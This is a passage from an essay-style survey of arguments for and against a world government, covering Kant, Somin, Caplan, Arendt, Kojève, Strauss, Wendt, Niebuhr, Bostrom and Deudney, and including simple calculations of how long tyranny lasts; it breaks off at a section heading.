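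The philosopher Pauline Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues that Kant has been misread. When he warned that a "universal monarchy" would become a soulless despotism, he meant an empire that forms when one strong state absorbs the others, not a federation that states join freely. Kleingeld also thinks he had a principled reason for starting with a league. People with no government have no legal rights to lose, so Kant thinks that forcing them into a state is always an improvement. States already have laws, and in the better ones the citizens make those laws themselves. A powerful state that forced them into a union would override their self-government. This holds even for the subjects of a brutal despot, who may want to be rid of him without wanting to join the union that offers to remove him.

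On this reading, the league is a step towards the world republic. By settling some disputes, it leaves states with more money for schools and more freedom to improve their constitutions. As they become better governed, they agree more about principles, until they are ready to unite willingly.

In *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State*, Fang (2024) disputes Kleingeld's reading, arguing that Kant thought any world state would be in greater danger of despotism than an ordinary state. Kant believed that most states had begun in violence, yet he expected them to reform, so a violent origin cannot explain the greater danger of a world state. In the 1793 warning about despotism that Walzer takes up, Kant also noted that states that grew too large had already fallen into despotism.

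Fang bases the explanation on Kant's account of public debate. Kant called the freedom to criticise the government in print the "sole palladium of the people's rights", meaning their only safeguard. People take part in such debate largely because laws affect their interests. Laws for the whole world would be abstract and remote, so most people would stop paying attention, and a handful of intellectuals could not put enough pressure on the ruler. Better technology would not necessarily help, because rulers have stronger reasons to use it for control than ordinary people have to use it to discuss distant affairs.

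Kant's text gives each of them some support. His passage on soulless despotism does describe one power overgrowing the rest, as Kleingeld says. But the reason Kant gives, that laws weaken as government spreads, would apply equally to a world state that everyone had joined freely. A federation might avoid the problem by leaving most laws to its members. Fang doubts that this would have satisfied Kant, who thought that local authorities hold their power only by permission of the supreme one. A modern federalist need not share that view of sovereignty.

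### Somewhere else to go

The English historian Edward Gibbon wrote in 1776 that when the Roman Empire came under the rule of one man, the world became "a safe and dreary prison for his enemies". In the divided Europe of Gibbon's time, a tyrant's enemy could usually find refuge abroad. After Louis XIV outlawed Protestant worship in France in 1685, well over 100,000 Protestants escaped despite his ban on leaving. The ruler of Brandenburg offered them land and relief from taxes.

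In *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017), Ilya Somin opposes a world state because nobody could leave it. Somin, an American law professor, is not a nationalist and favours nearly open borders. In a later version of the essay, for the Cato Institute, he argues that people choose better when they vote with their feet, by moving, than at the ballot box. A single ballot almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to study the issues, and they would have even less reason to study the problems of the whole world. A family that moves to another country gets the government it has chosen, so it has good reason to learn about that government first.

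People who stay behind can benefit too, because a government that wants to keep its workers and investors has to treat them reasonably well. A government can instead close its border. About three million people left East Germany before it built the Berlin Wall in 1961, and the wall kept most of the others in for 28 years. But when Hungary opened its border with Austria in 1989, tens of thousands of East Germans left that way while growing numbers demonstrated at home, and the wall fell within two months of the border opening.

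An obvious reply is that most people cannot leave their state now. Fewer than one person in 25 lives outside the country of their birth, and a garment worker in Dhaka who wants to live in Canada will probably never get a visa. A world state that let her move freely would give her a much wider choice of schools, employers and local laws. Somin admits this possibility, but he points out that many governments also restrict movement within their borders, and he would rather open the borders between existing states. Even by Somin's standard, a world state with free movement might be an improvement for the garment worker as long as its central government remained decent, since she could not escape a bad one by moving to another province.

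A refuge can also matter to people who will never reach it. Alexander Solzhenitsyn's account of the Soviet labour camps, *The Gulag Archipelago*, came out in Paris in 1973, when no Soviet publisher could publish it. Many Soviet citizens first heard it on foreign radio.

### Rivals who outlast a tyrant

Kant wrote in 1786 that "the danger of war is still today the sole thing that moderates despotism". A state needs wealth to defend itself, and Kant thought that people produce little wealth unless they have some freedom, so a ruler with rivals would weaken his own defenses by oppressing his subjects completely. Fang points out that the ruler of a world state would have no such reason to hold back.

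Rivals can also remove a tyrant by force, as the Allies did in Germany in 1945 and Vietnam did in Cambodia in 1979. In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the American economist Bryan Caplan notes that Hitler faced no serious opposition at home and thinks he would have ruled for life if he had followed a less aggressive foreign policy.

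Caplan argues that the weak point of totalitarian governments is succession. Stalin and Mao kept power until they died, but Khrushchev then released most of Stalin's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping largely returned Chinese farming to private hands. Caplan argues that these systems changed because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. The systems were very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good.

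Caplan thinks the most important reason was that they could see other countries. Senior officials were especially likely to travel, and they found that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A regime can cut itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad, and it may fall so far behind that its neighbours can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. It could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and its future leaders would never see a better way of life.

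This probably gives outsiders too much credit. Stalin had killed many of his own senior officials, so those who survived him had good reason to end the terror, whatever they knew about life in the West. Mao had twice driven Deng from office. The successors of a world despot might also want to be safe from one another. But officials can end a terror without giving up power, as Khrushchev and Deng did when they kept the one-party state.

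The rivals also have to be better than the tyranny. In George Orwell's novel *1984*, three totalitarian states divide the world and fight one another endlessly, and each uses the war to keep its people loyal. Officials in each state have nothing to envy in the others. Caplan thinks such a world would be more stable than the twentieth century was, though each extra independent country would make it more likely that one would liberalise and make the others look bad.

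Caplan admits that his numbers are guesswork, but he puts the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand at 5%. If the number of countries does not fall, he puts it at 0.1%, and if it falls to one, at 25%. These figures imply that he sees at most about a one in five chance of a single world government in that period. He expects unification to happen democratically or not at all, so the 25% mostly reflects the risk that a democratic world government would later decay, rather than the risk that a totalitarian state would conquer everybody else. Nick Bostrom, a co-editor of the book, suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that a democratic world government would have no free neighbours if it decayed.

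Caplan warned in a 2008 Econlib post that people who want a world government to prevent other catastrophes could help bring about this one. Peter Thiel shares this fear.

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, wrote in 1979 that the prospect of a world government would be "an invitation to prepare for world civil war" (quoted in Koenig-Archibugi 2024, *The Universal Republic*). He reasoned that a central authority would need enough power to control its strongest members. The more power it had, the more each member would lose if someone else captured it, so they would all fight to control it. No member could stay out of this struggle, as independent states often can when a neighbouring country fights over power. If the members kept their own armies, as Wendt's version of a world state allows, they could more easily resist a tyrant, but they would also be equipped for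 the war Waltz feared.

### Neighbours to copy and compare

The Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in 1742 that learning does best among several independent states that are close enough to trade and exchange ideas. Each state's scholars want to outdo their neighbours and are less likely to defer to a foreign authority than to one of their own. The French were devoted to Descartes's physics until other nations criticised it, and foreigners tested Newton's theory hardest. Hume thought China had progressed more slowly than one might expect because it was a single empire with one language and one set of customs, which let the authority of a teacher such as Confucius spread everywhere unopposed.

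Hume also thought that large governments slide into tyranny by degrees, because each act of violence falls on one part of the country and people in the other parts are too far away to notice or care. Ten years later he also made the opposite argument, that a republic is harder to set up in a large country but easier to preserve, because factions find it more difficult to combine. Madison later argued the same.

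In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that Europe's political division made the modern growth of science and industry possible. After the Roman Empire fell in the west, no power ever again ruled most of Europe, whereas rulers in China repeatedly rebuilt a single empire. Europe's rulers had to compete, and an inventor or a heretic whom one of them rejected could try another. Columbus, for example, failed to persuade the king of Portugal to pay for his voyage and then found support in Castile. Chinese admirals had no other government to ask when the Ming court ended their great voyages in the 1430s.

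This evidence is about growth more than freedom. Europe's competing powers fought one another for centuries and seized colonies overseas, so the evidence hardly shows that division was good for everybody. A world state founded now would already have modern science, although Scheidel's argument gives some reason to fear that it would advance science slowly.

A federation could keep many of the benefits of comparison. The American territory of Wyoming gave women the vote in 1869, and several western states followed long before the whole country did in 1920. But the central government has to allow such experiments, and no province can show people what life would be like without it. That comparison matters most to people who want to know whether their rulers are lying.

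### Arendt on citizenship

Hannah Arendt valued citizenship and thought that founding a world state would end it, even if the state governed well. In a passage from her essay "Karl Jaspers: Citizen of the World?", quoted by E-International Relations, she held that a citizen is by definition "a citizen among citizens of a country among countries", and that a single sovereign ruling the earth would be a "forbidding nightmare of tyranny".

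Arendt argued that politics requires people who differ and who limit one another's power. Fellow citizens limit what each of us may do, and borders limit the reach of our government. A world sovereign would have no equal to limit it. She also worried that police forces would replace armies once wars ended. She had seen what the police could do in totalitarian states, where they had become more powerful than the army.

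The limits on a world government may not have to come from outside. Judges and elected governors can limit a central government from within, as they do in many federations, and the citizens of a world state would still disagree about a great deal. Arendt's argument is strong against a single authority whose power nobody can divide or check, but weaker against a federation.

E-International Relations' *Arendt on the limits and possibilities of cosmopolitan politics* explains that Arendt still saw a use for the idea of world citizenship, as a standard for political judgement rather than something to build. An American voter, for instance, could ask how a tariff would look to a citizen of the world without wanting a world parliament to set the tariff.

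### How long a tyranny would last

An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on whether people can get rid of a tyranny once they have it. Suppose that in each decade a free government has a 5% chance of becoming a tyranny, and a tyranny has a 20% chance of giving way to a free government. Replacing one tyrant with another does not count, since assassins killed many Roman emperors without ending the rule of emperors. If *p* is the share of time that people spend under tyranny in the long run, changes in the two directions must balance:

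0.05(1 − *p*) = 0.2*p*

This gives *p* = 0.2, so people live under tyranny 20% of the time. If losing outsiders cuts the chance of escape from 20% to 1% and changes nothing else, *p* rises to 0.05/0.06, or 83%. The table also shows a case in between, and the chance that a government that starts out free will be a tyranny a century later.

| Chance per decade that a tyranny ends | Average length of a tyranny | Share of time under tyranny in the long run | Chance of tyranny a century after a free start |
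|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 years | 20% | 19% |
| 5% | 200 years | 50% | 33% |
| 1% | 1,000 years | 83% | 38% |

Free governments fall equally often in all three rows, lasting 200 years on average. To bring the last row back to 20% in the long run, a free world state would have to fall only a twentieth as often, with a 0.25% chance each decade. The founders might never see the difference, because much of the extra tyranny comes after the first century.

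Somin offers a similar calculation for a world democracy with a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year. The chance that it becomes one within a century is 63%. Somin gives 37%, which is the chance that the democracy survives, so the correct figure strengthens his case.

Suppose instead that there are ten states, each with the original chances of 5% and 20%, and that none affects the others. Each is a tyranny 20% of the time, so all ten are tyrannies at once about one time in ten million. On average, two of the ten are tyrannies, so a typical person is no safer than under a world state with the same two chances. The advantage is that some states are almost always free, and their presence may keep the chance of escape as high as 20%.

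Real states do not fall into tyranny independently of one another. Between 1938 and 1941, German conquest and the governments allied with Germany ended democracy in most of the European countries that still had it. If a common cause put all ten states under tyranny in one decade out of every thousand, that would be about ten thousand times more frequent than calculated, but still far rarer than tyranny under a single government in any row of the table.

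### When outsiders make things worse

Outsiders can also help bring down free governments. Germany ended democracy in Czechoslovakia in 1939. The United States and Britain helped overthrow Iran's elected prime minister in 1953, and in 1968 Soviet tanks ended the Czechoslovak communists' reforms. During the Cold War both superpowers armed dictators because they feared the other side would gain if those dictators fell. Even without an invasion, governments often restrict their citizens' liberty when they expect a war. Kleingeld points out that Kant thought so too, although he also thought the danger of war kept despots in check.

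A world state would remove these foreign threats. If this halved the chance that a free government falls, from 5% to 2.5% a decade, while the chance of escape stayed at 1%, people would spend 71% of the time under tyranny instead of 83%. If the chance of escape were instead 5%, the share would be 33%. The result depends most on how likely tyrannies would be to end without outsiders, which is unknown because there has never been a world government.

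### Whether a world democracy could survive

Mathias Koenig-Archibugi, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, thinks critics have been too quick to assume the worst. In his book he defends a "universal republic", a democratic federation in which national and local governments would make most decisions. He rules out founding it by force, because nine states have nuclear weapons and the world has 27 million soldiers and paramilitaries on active duty. That leaves only a voluntary union, which would also meet Kant's objection as Kleingeld understands it.

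Koenig-Archibugi (2025), in *A Democratic Global Polity is More Feasible and Desirable than Many Think*, summarises his test of whether such a republic would last. He trained a statistical model on 120 years of records from most of the world's countries to find the features that best predict how long a democracy survives. These include wealth, inequality and the mixture of languages and religions. He then gave the model a hypothetical country with the features of the whole world. It predicted that democracy would survive there about as well as it has, on average, in the countries that have been democratic at some time since 1900.

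This is useful evidence against the view that the world's diversity and inequality would doom a global democracy. It is less reassuring about tyranny, because the average includes Germany's Weimar Republic, which lasted 14 years, and many other democracies that failed. Citizens of every country in the data could also compare it with other countries, and some could leave, so the model cannot show what would happen to a democracy with no outside. The model concerns how long democracies last, so it is relevant to the 5% in the example but not to the chance of escape.

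Critics also fear that some peoples would be permanent minorities. According to a *Book review* by Democracy Without Borders, a group that campaigns for global democracy, Koenig-Archibugi finds little evidence for this. He argues that minorities would have more influence in a republic with a global parliament than in a league, where mainly governments have a voice. That seems plausible for the Kurds, who would elect members to a parliament but have no government to represent them in a league.

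Somin doubts that federal limits on a world government would hold. In the United States, Canada and Australia, central governments have gained power over time, often during emergencies. India's central government went further in 1975, when the country was a federal democracy of about 600 million people. Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency, jailed thousands of opponents and censored the press. The constitution's federal safeguards did not stop her, and when the government of Tamil Nadu resisted, she dismissed it. In 1977 she called an election, apparently expecting to win, and left office when she lost. Historians still disagree about why she risked an election, but some think criticism from foreign democracies influenced her. Under a world government, there would be no foreign democracies to criticize the leader.

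## The argument that rivalry between states ends in one state

The warnings about tyranny assume that people can still decide whether to have a world state. Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher, and Alexander Wendt, whose minimal version of a world state was discussed earlier, argue that rivalry between states will eventually lead to a single state. They start from Hegel's idea of a struggle for recognition.

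To recognise someone, in this sense, is to acknowledge her as a person whose claims count. A tenant farmer may eat well and still hate taking off his hat to a landlord who never nods back. He wants the landlord to treat him as an equal, and Hegel thought people would risk their lives for such recognition.

### Kojève's final state

Kojève lectured on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s and later became a French trade official. *Global Governance and Justice in the Debate Between Leo Strauss and Alexandre Kojève* (Frost 2023) sets out Kojève's version of Hegel's story of the Master and the Slave. At first, everyone wants recognition and nobody will give it, so people fight for prestige alone. One fighter comes to fear death more than he wants recognition, gives in and becomes the other's Slave. But the Master gains little, because he despises the only person who recognises him. The Slave has to work,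 and over time he sees proof of his own worth in the things he makes.

For Kojève, the rest of history is the Slave's slow rise. Christianity gave him a new Master, God, who recognised the worth of every believer. Under capitalism, property became the Master, but it encouraged people to work and to gain power over nature. Finally, the soldiers of the French Revolution and of Napoleon risked their lives so that all citizens could recognise one another as equals. Kojève thought history had essentially ended there, and that people only had to spread the result around the world.

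Kojève called the outcome the "universal and homogeneous state". It is universal because it includes everyone and gives no advantage to any nationality, race or sex. It is homogeneous because it has no classes and all its citizens have the same rights and duties. They need not share a language or a religion, but the state recognises them only as individual citizens, so it has no obvious reason to protect the Makah or the Kurds as peoples.

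Kojève did not expect the powerful to give up their advantages peacefully. According to a passage quoted in *The Long View*, a review of the debate, he thought that "the revolutionary action of the tyrant" would bring about the final state.

### Strauss's reply

Leo Strauss, a German-born political philosopher who taught in Chicago, published *On Tyranny*, a study of an ancient Greek dialogue, in 1948. Kojève reviewed it, and later editions include his review and Strauss's reply.

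Strauss first objected that the final state would leave nothing worth striving for. Kojève held that people become fully human by fighting and working. In a state that had ended all the fighting and most of the work, they would therefore lose what made them human. Strauss compared them to Nietzsche's "last man", who wants only comfort.

Strauss also doubted that many people would be satisfied. Kojève had admitted that only the head of the state would be completely satisfied at first, and Strauss saw little reason to expect the others to be content with equal rights, because people's passions often make them unhappy with arrangements they have good reason to accept. Some would rebel, even without hope of success, because they could no longer do anything great.

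His last objection was that the state would be a tyranny. Since most people are not wise, they would probably not choose a wise ruler, and an unwise one would have to silence anyone who questioned whether the state was the end of history. Philosophers had survived earlier tyrants by hiding or going abroad, but they could not escape a universal one.

Kojève conceded much of this in a 1950 letter. He wrote that people in the final state would no longer be human in the historical sense. They would be "automata" satisfied by sport, art and sex, and the tyrant would be a cog in their machine.

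He probably conceded too much. People researching cancer or raising a difficult child have plenty to strive for, whoever commands the army. Burns (2015), in *What's Wrong With a World State*, makes a later version of the objection, arguing that a world without rival countries could have no "finest hour" like the one Churchill asked of the British in 1940. But the British were admirable in 1940 because they faced a terrible danger, and nobody should want another such danger just so that people can respond admirably. Strauss's warning about tyranny is more serious. It adds to the argument about exit, because a state whose authority rests on a theory of history has a special reason to silence people who doubt the theory.

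### Wendt's five stages

Wendt (2003), in *Why a World State is Inevitable*, applies the struggle for recognition to states. Increasingly destructive weapons push states to unite, but he does not think fear alone would be enough. States that can deter one another may prefer a stand-off, and states that distrust one another will not disarm in favour of an authority that does not yet exist.

They must also come to see themselves as one group, and he thinks that recognition brings this about. When European states recognised one another's sovereignty in 1648, each gained a separate legal standing. But that standing existed only because they all accepted certain rules, so they also became members of a society with an interest in defending it. Wendt expects this process to pass through five stages:

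1. **A system of states.** States treat one another as enemies with no rights. A strong state may conquer a weak one, but the conquered eventually rebel if their rulers do not recognise them. Equally strong states wear each other out until they agree to recognise each other.
2. **A society of states.** States accept one another's right to exist but still fight limited wars, over territory for instance. These wars become more expensive, and people grow less willing to die in them when their country's survival is not at stake.
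3. **World society.** States settle their disputes peacefully and recognise foreigners as individuals. But they have no duty to help one another, so a single aggressive government can threaten the peace.
4. **Collective security.** All states defend any state that comes under attack. But each is still sovereign, so it can leave, rearm and stop recognising the others.
5. **The world state.** A common authority makes recognition binding, and no member may go to war on its own.

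States can skip stages or slip back. Wendt considers what would have happened if Germany and its allies had conquered the world in the Second World War. He thinks their subjects would either have broken up the empire or won recognition from their conquerors and so turned it into a stable world state. He guesses that a world state will emerge within 100 to 200 years, but he says the theory does not depend on this guess.

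### Pooled force and separate peoples

Wendt's world state needs to pool only organised violence, so its members could keep their own ways of life. They could even keep their armies if a common authority could command a joint response to threats and enforce it. That authority would not need a single leader, since its decisions could come out of broad public debate. Wendt thinks the European Union would be a world state if it completed its integration and then covered the globe.

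This state would recognise groups as well as individuals. In a war, soldiers may kill a conscript because of his country, whatever he has done himself. Wendt concludes that foreigners cannot fully recognise a person unless they also recognise her group. A people that joins a larger union will want the union to accept it as distinct, so he thinks a world state is possible only if it embraces nationalism.

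This is a good but incomplete answer to the homogeneity argument. Wendt starts with states and sets aside struggles within them, so he does not say how a Kurd or a Breton would gain recognition. In *Why a World State is Democratically Necessary*, the transcript of a 2014 talk, Wendt (2015) also argues that liberals cannot consistently defend immigration controls. A world state that acted on this and opened every border would do much more than pool force. A small people could lose its language to newcomers even if the central government never interfered with its schools.

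### Equality without a common ruler

Many people who reject a world state would accept collective security. Wendt goes further mainly because he thinks recognition that nobody can enforce depends on goodwill. A powerful neighbour may treat your country as an equal for decades, but he thinks this is only charity while the neighbour keeps the right to change its mind and attack. Philip Pettit similarly argues about individuals that a slave whose master never interferes with him is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time.

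Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905 without a war, and the two countries have lived in peace ever since with no common ruler. Either could in principle attack the other, yet Norwegians do not seem to lack recognition from Swedes. It may even mean more to them because the Swedes give it freely. Wendt himself says that forced recognition is not really recognition, yet he wants to enforce it. He could answer that states would bind themselves freely, as people do by signing a contract. But this is true only of the founders, since their grandchildren would be born into a union they could not leave.

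A common ruler also brings back the original problem of exposure to a stronger power. Wendt takes from Schmitt the idea that a sovereign can decide who is outside the community and may therefore be killed. A world state would have this power too. Small countries would be safer from their neighbours, but they would depend on the goodwill of the central government, or on courts that could restrain it.

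Wendt replies that the present order is already a despotism towards foreigners. The Iraqis who died after the United States invaded their country in 2003 had no say in the invasion, and their families could not hold anyone to account. He is right that this is a serious injustice, but it does not follow that only a world state could remedy it. The European Court of Human Rights, for example, hears complaints against 46 sovereign states and has no police. But the court's weakness also supports Wendt's argument. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Council of Europe, which runs the court, expelled Russia, but the judges could not stop the war. So equals can recognise each other without a common ruler when neither wants to attack, but they may need one to protect them from a great power that does.

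### How long inequality can last

Stable inequality would also block the path to Wendt's world state. He admits that unequal orders have often lasted a long time, because the people at the bottom feared for their lives, thought they deserved no better or could not organise a revolt. He argues that these orders fail in the long run, partly because holding people down is expensive and partly because masters are not satisfied with recognition from people they look down on.

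The claim about masters is doubtful. A slave owner in Virginia did not need his slaves' respect, because he had the respect of other slave owners. Great powers can likewise get recognition from one another. Most of the pressure for equality therefore has to come from weaker states, and it may take centuries to succeed. Korea's kings accepted a rank below the Chinese emperor from about 1400 until 1895, and for most of that time they governed Korea with little interference. Since 1945, only five countries have had a veto in the UN Security Council. Many governments resent this, but hardly any have left the United Nations over it.

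Wendt expects weak states and groups to acquire weapons that threaten the strong, who will then prefer a shared law to constant danger. But the strong might respond by policing the weak more harshly, or by offering them money and trade. Even if an unequal order is unstable, its collapse need not produce an equal one.

### Inevitable or only possible

As evidence for his theory, Wendt cites an estimate that there were 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BCE, compared with about 200 today. But conquest caused most of that fall, and in his theory states give up conquest at the second stage. The number of states has also risen recently. The United Nations had 51 members in 1945 and has 193 now, mainly because colonies became independent. Wendt thinks this supports his theory too, because the colonies were fighting for recognition, which he says peoples must have before they can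 unite. But if both a fall and a rise in the number of states support the theory, counting states does little to test it.

Shannon (2005), in *Wendt's Violation of the Constructivist Project*, makes a more basic criticism. Wendt helped found constructivism, a school of thought which holds that states' identities and interests depend on shared ideas, so people can change them. Shannon argues that the theory of the world state neglects human choice while also relying on it. He thinks that a world state is possible, but that history can go backwards as well as forwards.

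Wendt anticipated part of this in his 2003 article, arguing that people's choices determine how the system changes and how fast, while the system as a whole makes only one outcome stable. Similarly, a puppy grows into a dog without intending to, though it may die first. But biologists know how puppies develop from watching many of them grow up, and nobody has seen a system of states reach its final form.

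A prediction with no time limit is also easier to defend than it looks. If separate states had, say, a 5% chance of uniting in any century, a world state would become more likely than not after 14 centuries, and practically certain given unlimited time. By the same reasoning, a world state with any steady chance of breaking up would eventually do so. Wendt therefore needs to show that union would be more stable than division. He says that nothing inside a world state would make its collapse necessary, because an authority that recognised everyone could settle the remaining struggles by law.

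Quebec offers some evidence on each side. Its people have equal rights in a democratic federation, but 49.4% of voters chose sovereignty in a 1995 referendum, so equal citizenship had not satisfied them. They accepted the result peacefully, though, which is how Wendt thinks struggles for recognition would go in a world state. If a few more people had voted yes, Canada might have broken up without any injustice or war.

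Wendt replied to Shannon in the same issue of the journal. In his 2014 talk he still called a world state inevitable, but he now thought the explanation also needed a moral argument. People who believe in democracy think that power should answer to the people it affects, and liberals believe that everyone has a right not to be killed arbitrarily. Neither belief fits with letting about 190 governments decide for themselves which foreigners to kill. Wendt expects Americans to notice the contradiction eventually and "choose their better half".

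That is a substantial concession to Shannon. Whether Americans will give up an advantage because it conflicts with their principles depends on what they choose. The argument also assumes that the whole world will first become liberal and democratic.

### Whether community must come before government

The atomic bomb revived the movement for world government, as Fagley noted in *World Government vs. World Community* (1946). The American theologian Reinhold Niebuhr thought the movement's supporters had the order of events wrong. In "The Illusion of World Government" (1949), he argued that the world's need for a government does not show that it can have one.

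Niebuhr argued that governments "are not created by fiat", because people obey a new authority only if they already feel that they belong together. He also argued that a government has only a limited ability to unite a divided community. Police can deal with a few criminals when most people support the law, but they cannot hold together a population whose main groups reject it. So a world government that came too early would have to rule by force. Niebuhr did not think fear of a new war would create the missing community, since peoples had often united against a common enemy but never because they were afraid of each other.

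Wendt agrees with Niebuhr that community comes before government. In his theory, states learn to see an attack on one as an attack on all before they hand over their sovereignty. He is more hopeful than Niebuhr about what can unite them. He suggests that a world state could define itself against the wars of its own past, as Germany now defines itself against the Nazi state.

History is more complicated than either of them suggests, because many states came first and built their nations afterwards. When Italy united in 1861, at most about a tenth of its people spoke Italian. Tanzania, which became independent in 1961, has more than 100 ethnic groups. Its government taught in Swahili, had schools teach a common history and abolished the powers of the traditional chiefs. In *Tribe or Nation?* (2004), the economist Edward Miguel compared a rural district there with a similar one in Kenya, whose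 leaders had done much less to build a nation. Ethnically mixed communities in the Kenyan district raised less money for their schools than other communities there, while those in the Tanzanian district raised about as much as the rest.

This counts against Niebuhr's second point, since the Tanzanian government seems to have created a good deal of community. His first point has more support, because force usually came before nation-building. Italy's new government sent around 100,000 soldiers to put down revolts in the south, and German and British colonial rulers had put Tanzania's peoples under one government. Even Switzerland, whose cantons had been allies for centuries, adopted its federal constitution only after a short civil war in 1847. Unions that began by agreement, without much common feeling, have often failed. Egypt and Syria merged in 1958 and separated in 1961, and the West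 Indies Federation lasted from 1958 to 1962.

If governments can build communities mainly after conquest, that is little help to people who want to found a world state peacefully. According to *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Niebuhr decided around 1960 that nuclear weapons had made such a state logically necessary, but still could not say how to achieve it.

Judging by the European Union, government and community can grow together. In 1951, only six years after the war, France, West Germany and four other countries agreed to put their coal and steel industries under a common authority. They gave it few powers at first, and their successors added more as people got used to working together. The members have since shared a currency and a court without much common feeling. But as Wendt points out, they have handed over least in defence, and control of armed force is the one power his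 world state cannot do without.

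## Common dangers as a reason for a single authority

Wendt doubts that fear of weapons alone would unite the world's states, but many people have argued that it ought to. Their argument has four steps:

1. Some inventions, such as nuclear weapons, could kill a large part of the human race.
2. We cannot rely on separate states to prevent this, because each has its own reasons to take risks that endanger everyone.
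3. Only an authority above all the states could prevent it reliably.
4. So there should be such an authority, unless it would be as dangerous as the disasters it prevented.

Albert Einstein made this case in the *Atlantic* in November 1945, three months after the bombing of Hiroshima. He guessed that a nuclear war might kill two-thirds of the people on earth. He wanted the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union to found a world government and commit all their armed forces to it. It would have power over military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority. He admitted that he feared the tyranny of a world government, but he feared another war more. In "The Way Out", his chapter in *One World or None* (1946), he again argued that nations would be safe only if a supranational organisation controlled military power.

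No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but that is weak evidence that Einstein was wrong about separate states. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1% a year since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, the world would still have had a 46% chance of avoiding one in the 77 years since. At the same risk, it would have only a 37% chance of avoiding one in the next hundred years.

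### An urn of inventions

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), extends the argument to future inventions. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a drawn ball back, and Bostrom thinks they have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

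Making a nuclear bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. A government might ban research in nuclear physics, but students would work out why, and scientists abroad would make the same discovery. It might also confiscate all the glass it could find, but pieces would remain everywhere. Extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would destroy many cities.

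Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or the loss of more than half the world's output for over a decade. The default condition is one in which states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible crimes, no reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their security is at stake, and people's motives vary so much that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

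Two capacities could stabilise such a world. One is preventive policing that almost never fails. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people worldwide, would use a city-destroying weapon whatever the punishment. To stop them, a state might make everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, and use software to monitor the feeds for suspicious activity. If this cost about $140 per person a year, governments could monitor everyone for less than 1% of world output.

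The other capacity is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate. Suppose a new weapon gave a decisive advantage to whichever state struck first. All states would be better off if nobody used it, but each would be afraid to wait. Better policing within each state would not solve this problem, and Bostrom notes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on governments that were very good at taxing and conscripting their people. An authority over all the states could ban the weapon and send inspectors to enforce the ban.

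How much this authority would have to interfere with particular peoples depends on who can cause a disaster. If only a state can build the weapon, inspecting laboratories and factories is enough, and the authority can leave schools and family law alone. But someone would have to monitor every kitchen if anyone could build the weapon in one. Bostrom considers a state that refuses to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects their privacy. He thinks other states would have good reason to complain if a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, however well that state governed itself in other respects. Many Amish will not have a telephone in the house, so they could hardly accept having to wear cameras around their necks. Protecting everyone from this kind of danger might require ending some ways of life.

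Bostrom also lists the dangers of a world government. It would be a "single point of failure", and if a harmful ideology or a special interest captured it, it might never allow experiments that could reveal a better way to live. He does not judge whether the benefits would outweigh these dangers. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives people a reason to develop both capacities, and that this reason grows stronger the more likely the hypothesis is to be true.

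### Restraint without a ruler

The American political theorist Daniel Deudney denies that states need an authority above them to escape these dangers. In *Bounding Power* (2007), he agrees with Einstein that nuclear weapons have made it too dangerous for states to live without common restraints. But a world state, he argues, would control the same weapons, and its subjects would have no protection from whoever gave the orders. He has a similar worry about today's nuclear-armed states, because a president may have only minutes to decide on war and no time to consult anyone.

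Deudney wants states to bind one another so that none can act alone or rule the rest. His model is the United States before the Civil War, when the member states had their own militias, the federal army was small, and people disagreed about whether the union or its members had the final say. For nuclear weapons, this would mean deep cuts, mutual inspection and slower launch procedures, so that no leader could start a war quickly or in secret.

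Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes under military rule. Since 1991 a joint agency has sent inspectors from each country to the other's nuclear sites, and neither country has built a bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union went further in a 1987 treaty, destroying nearly 2,700 missiles while each kept inspectors at one of the other's factories. But the United States left in 2019 after accusing Russia of building a missile the treaty prohibited, and no court could settle the dispute and make both countries stay.

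Mutual restraint seems to work best when cheating is slow, easy to see and not very rewarding. But Bostrom wants cooperation to hold even when states have very strong incentives to cheat or refuse to join. If a hidden weapon could win a war in a day, Deudney's inspectors would have to find it before anyone used it. A world state would need equally good inspectors, since a province can hide a laboratory too. It could act faster on what they found, but nobody could act against a world government that was hiding the weapon itself.

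The American union is also an awkward model, because it ended in a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people. Deudney can reply that a world state might have a civil war too, as Waltz feared, with one side holding more of the weapons.

### Fear as the path to a world state

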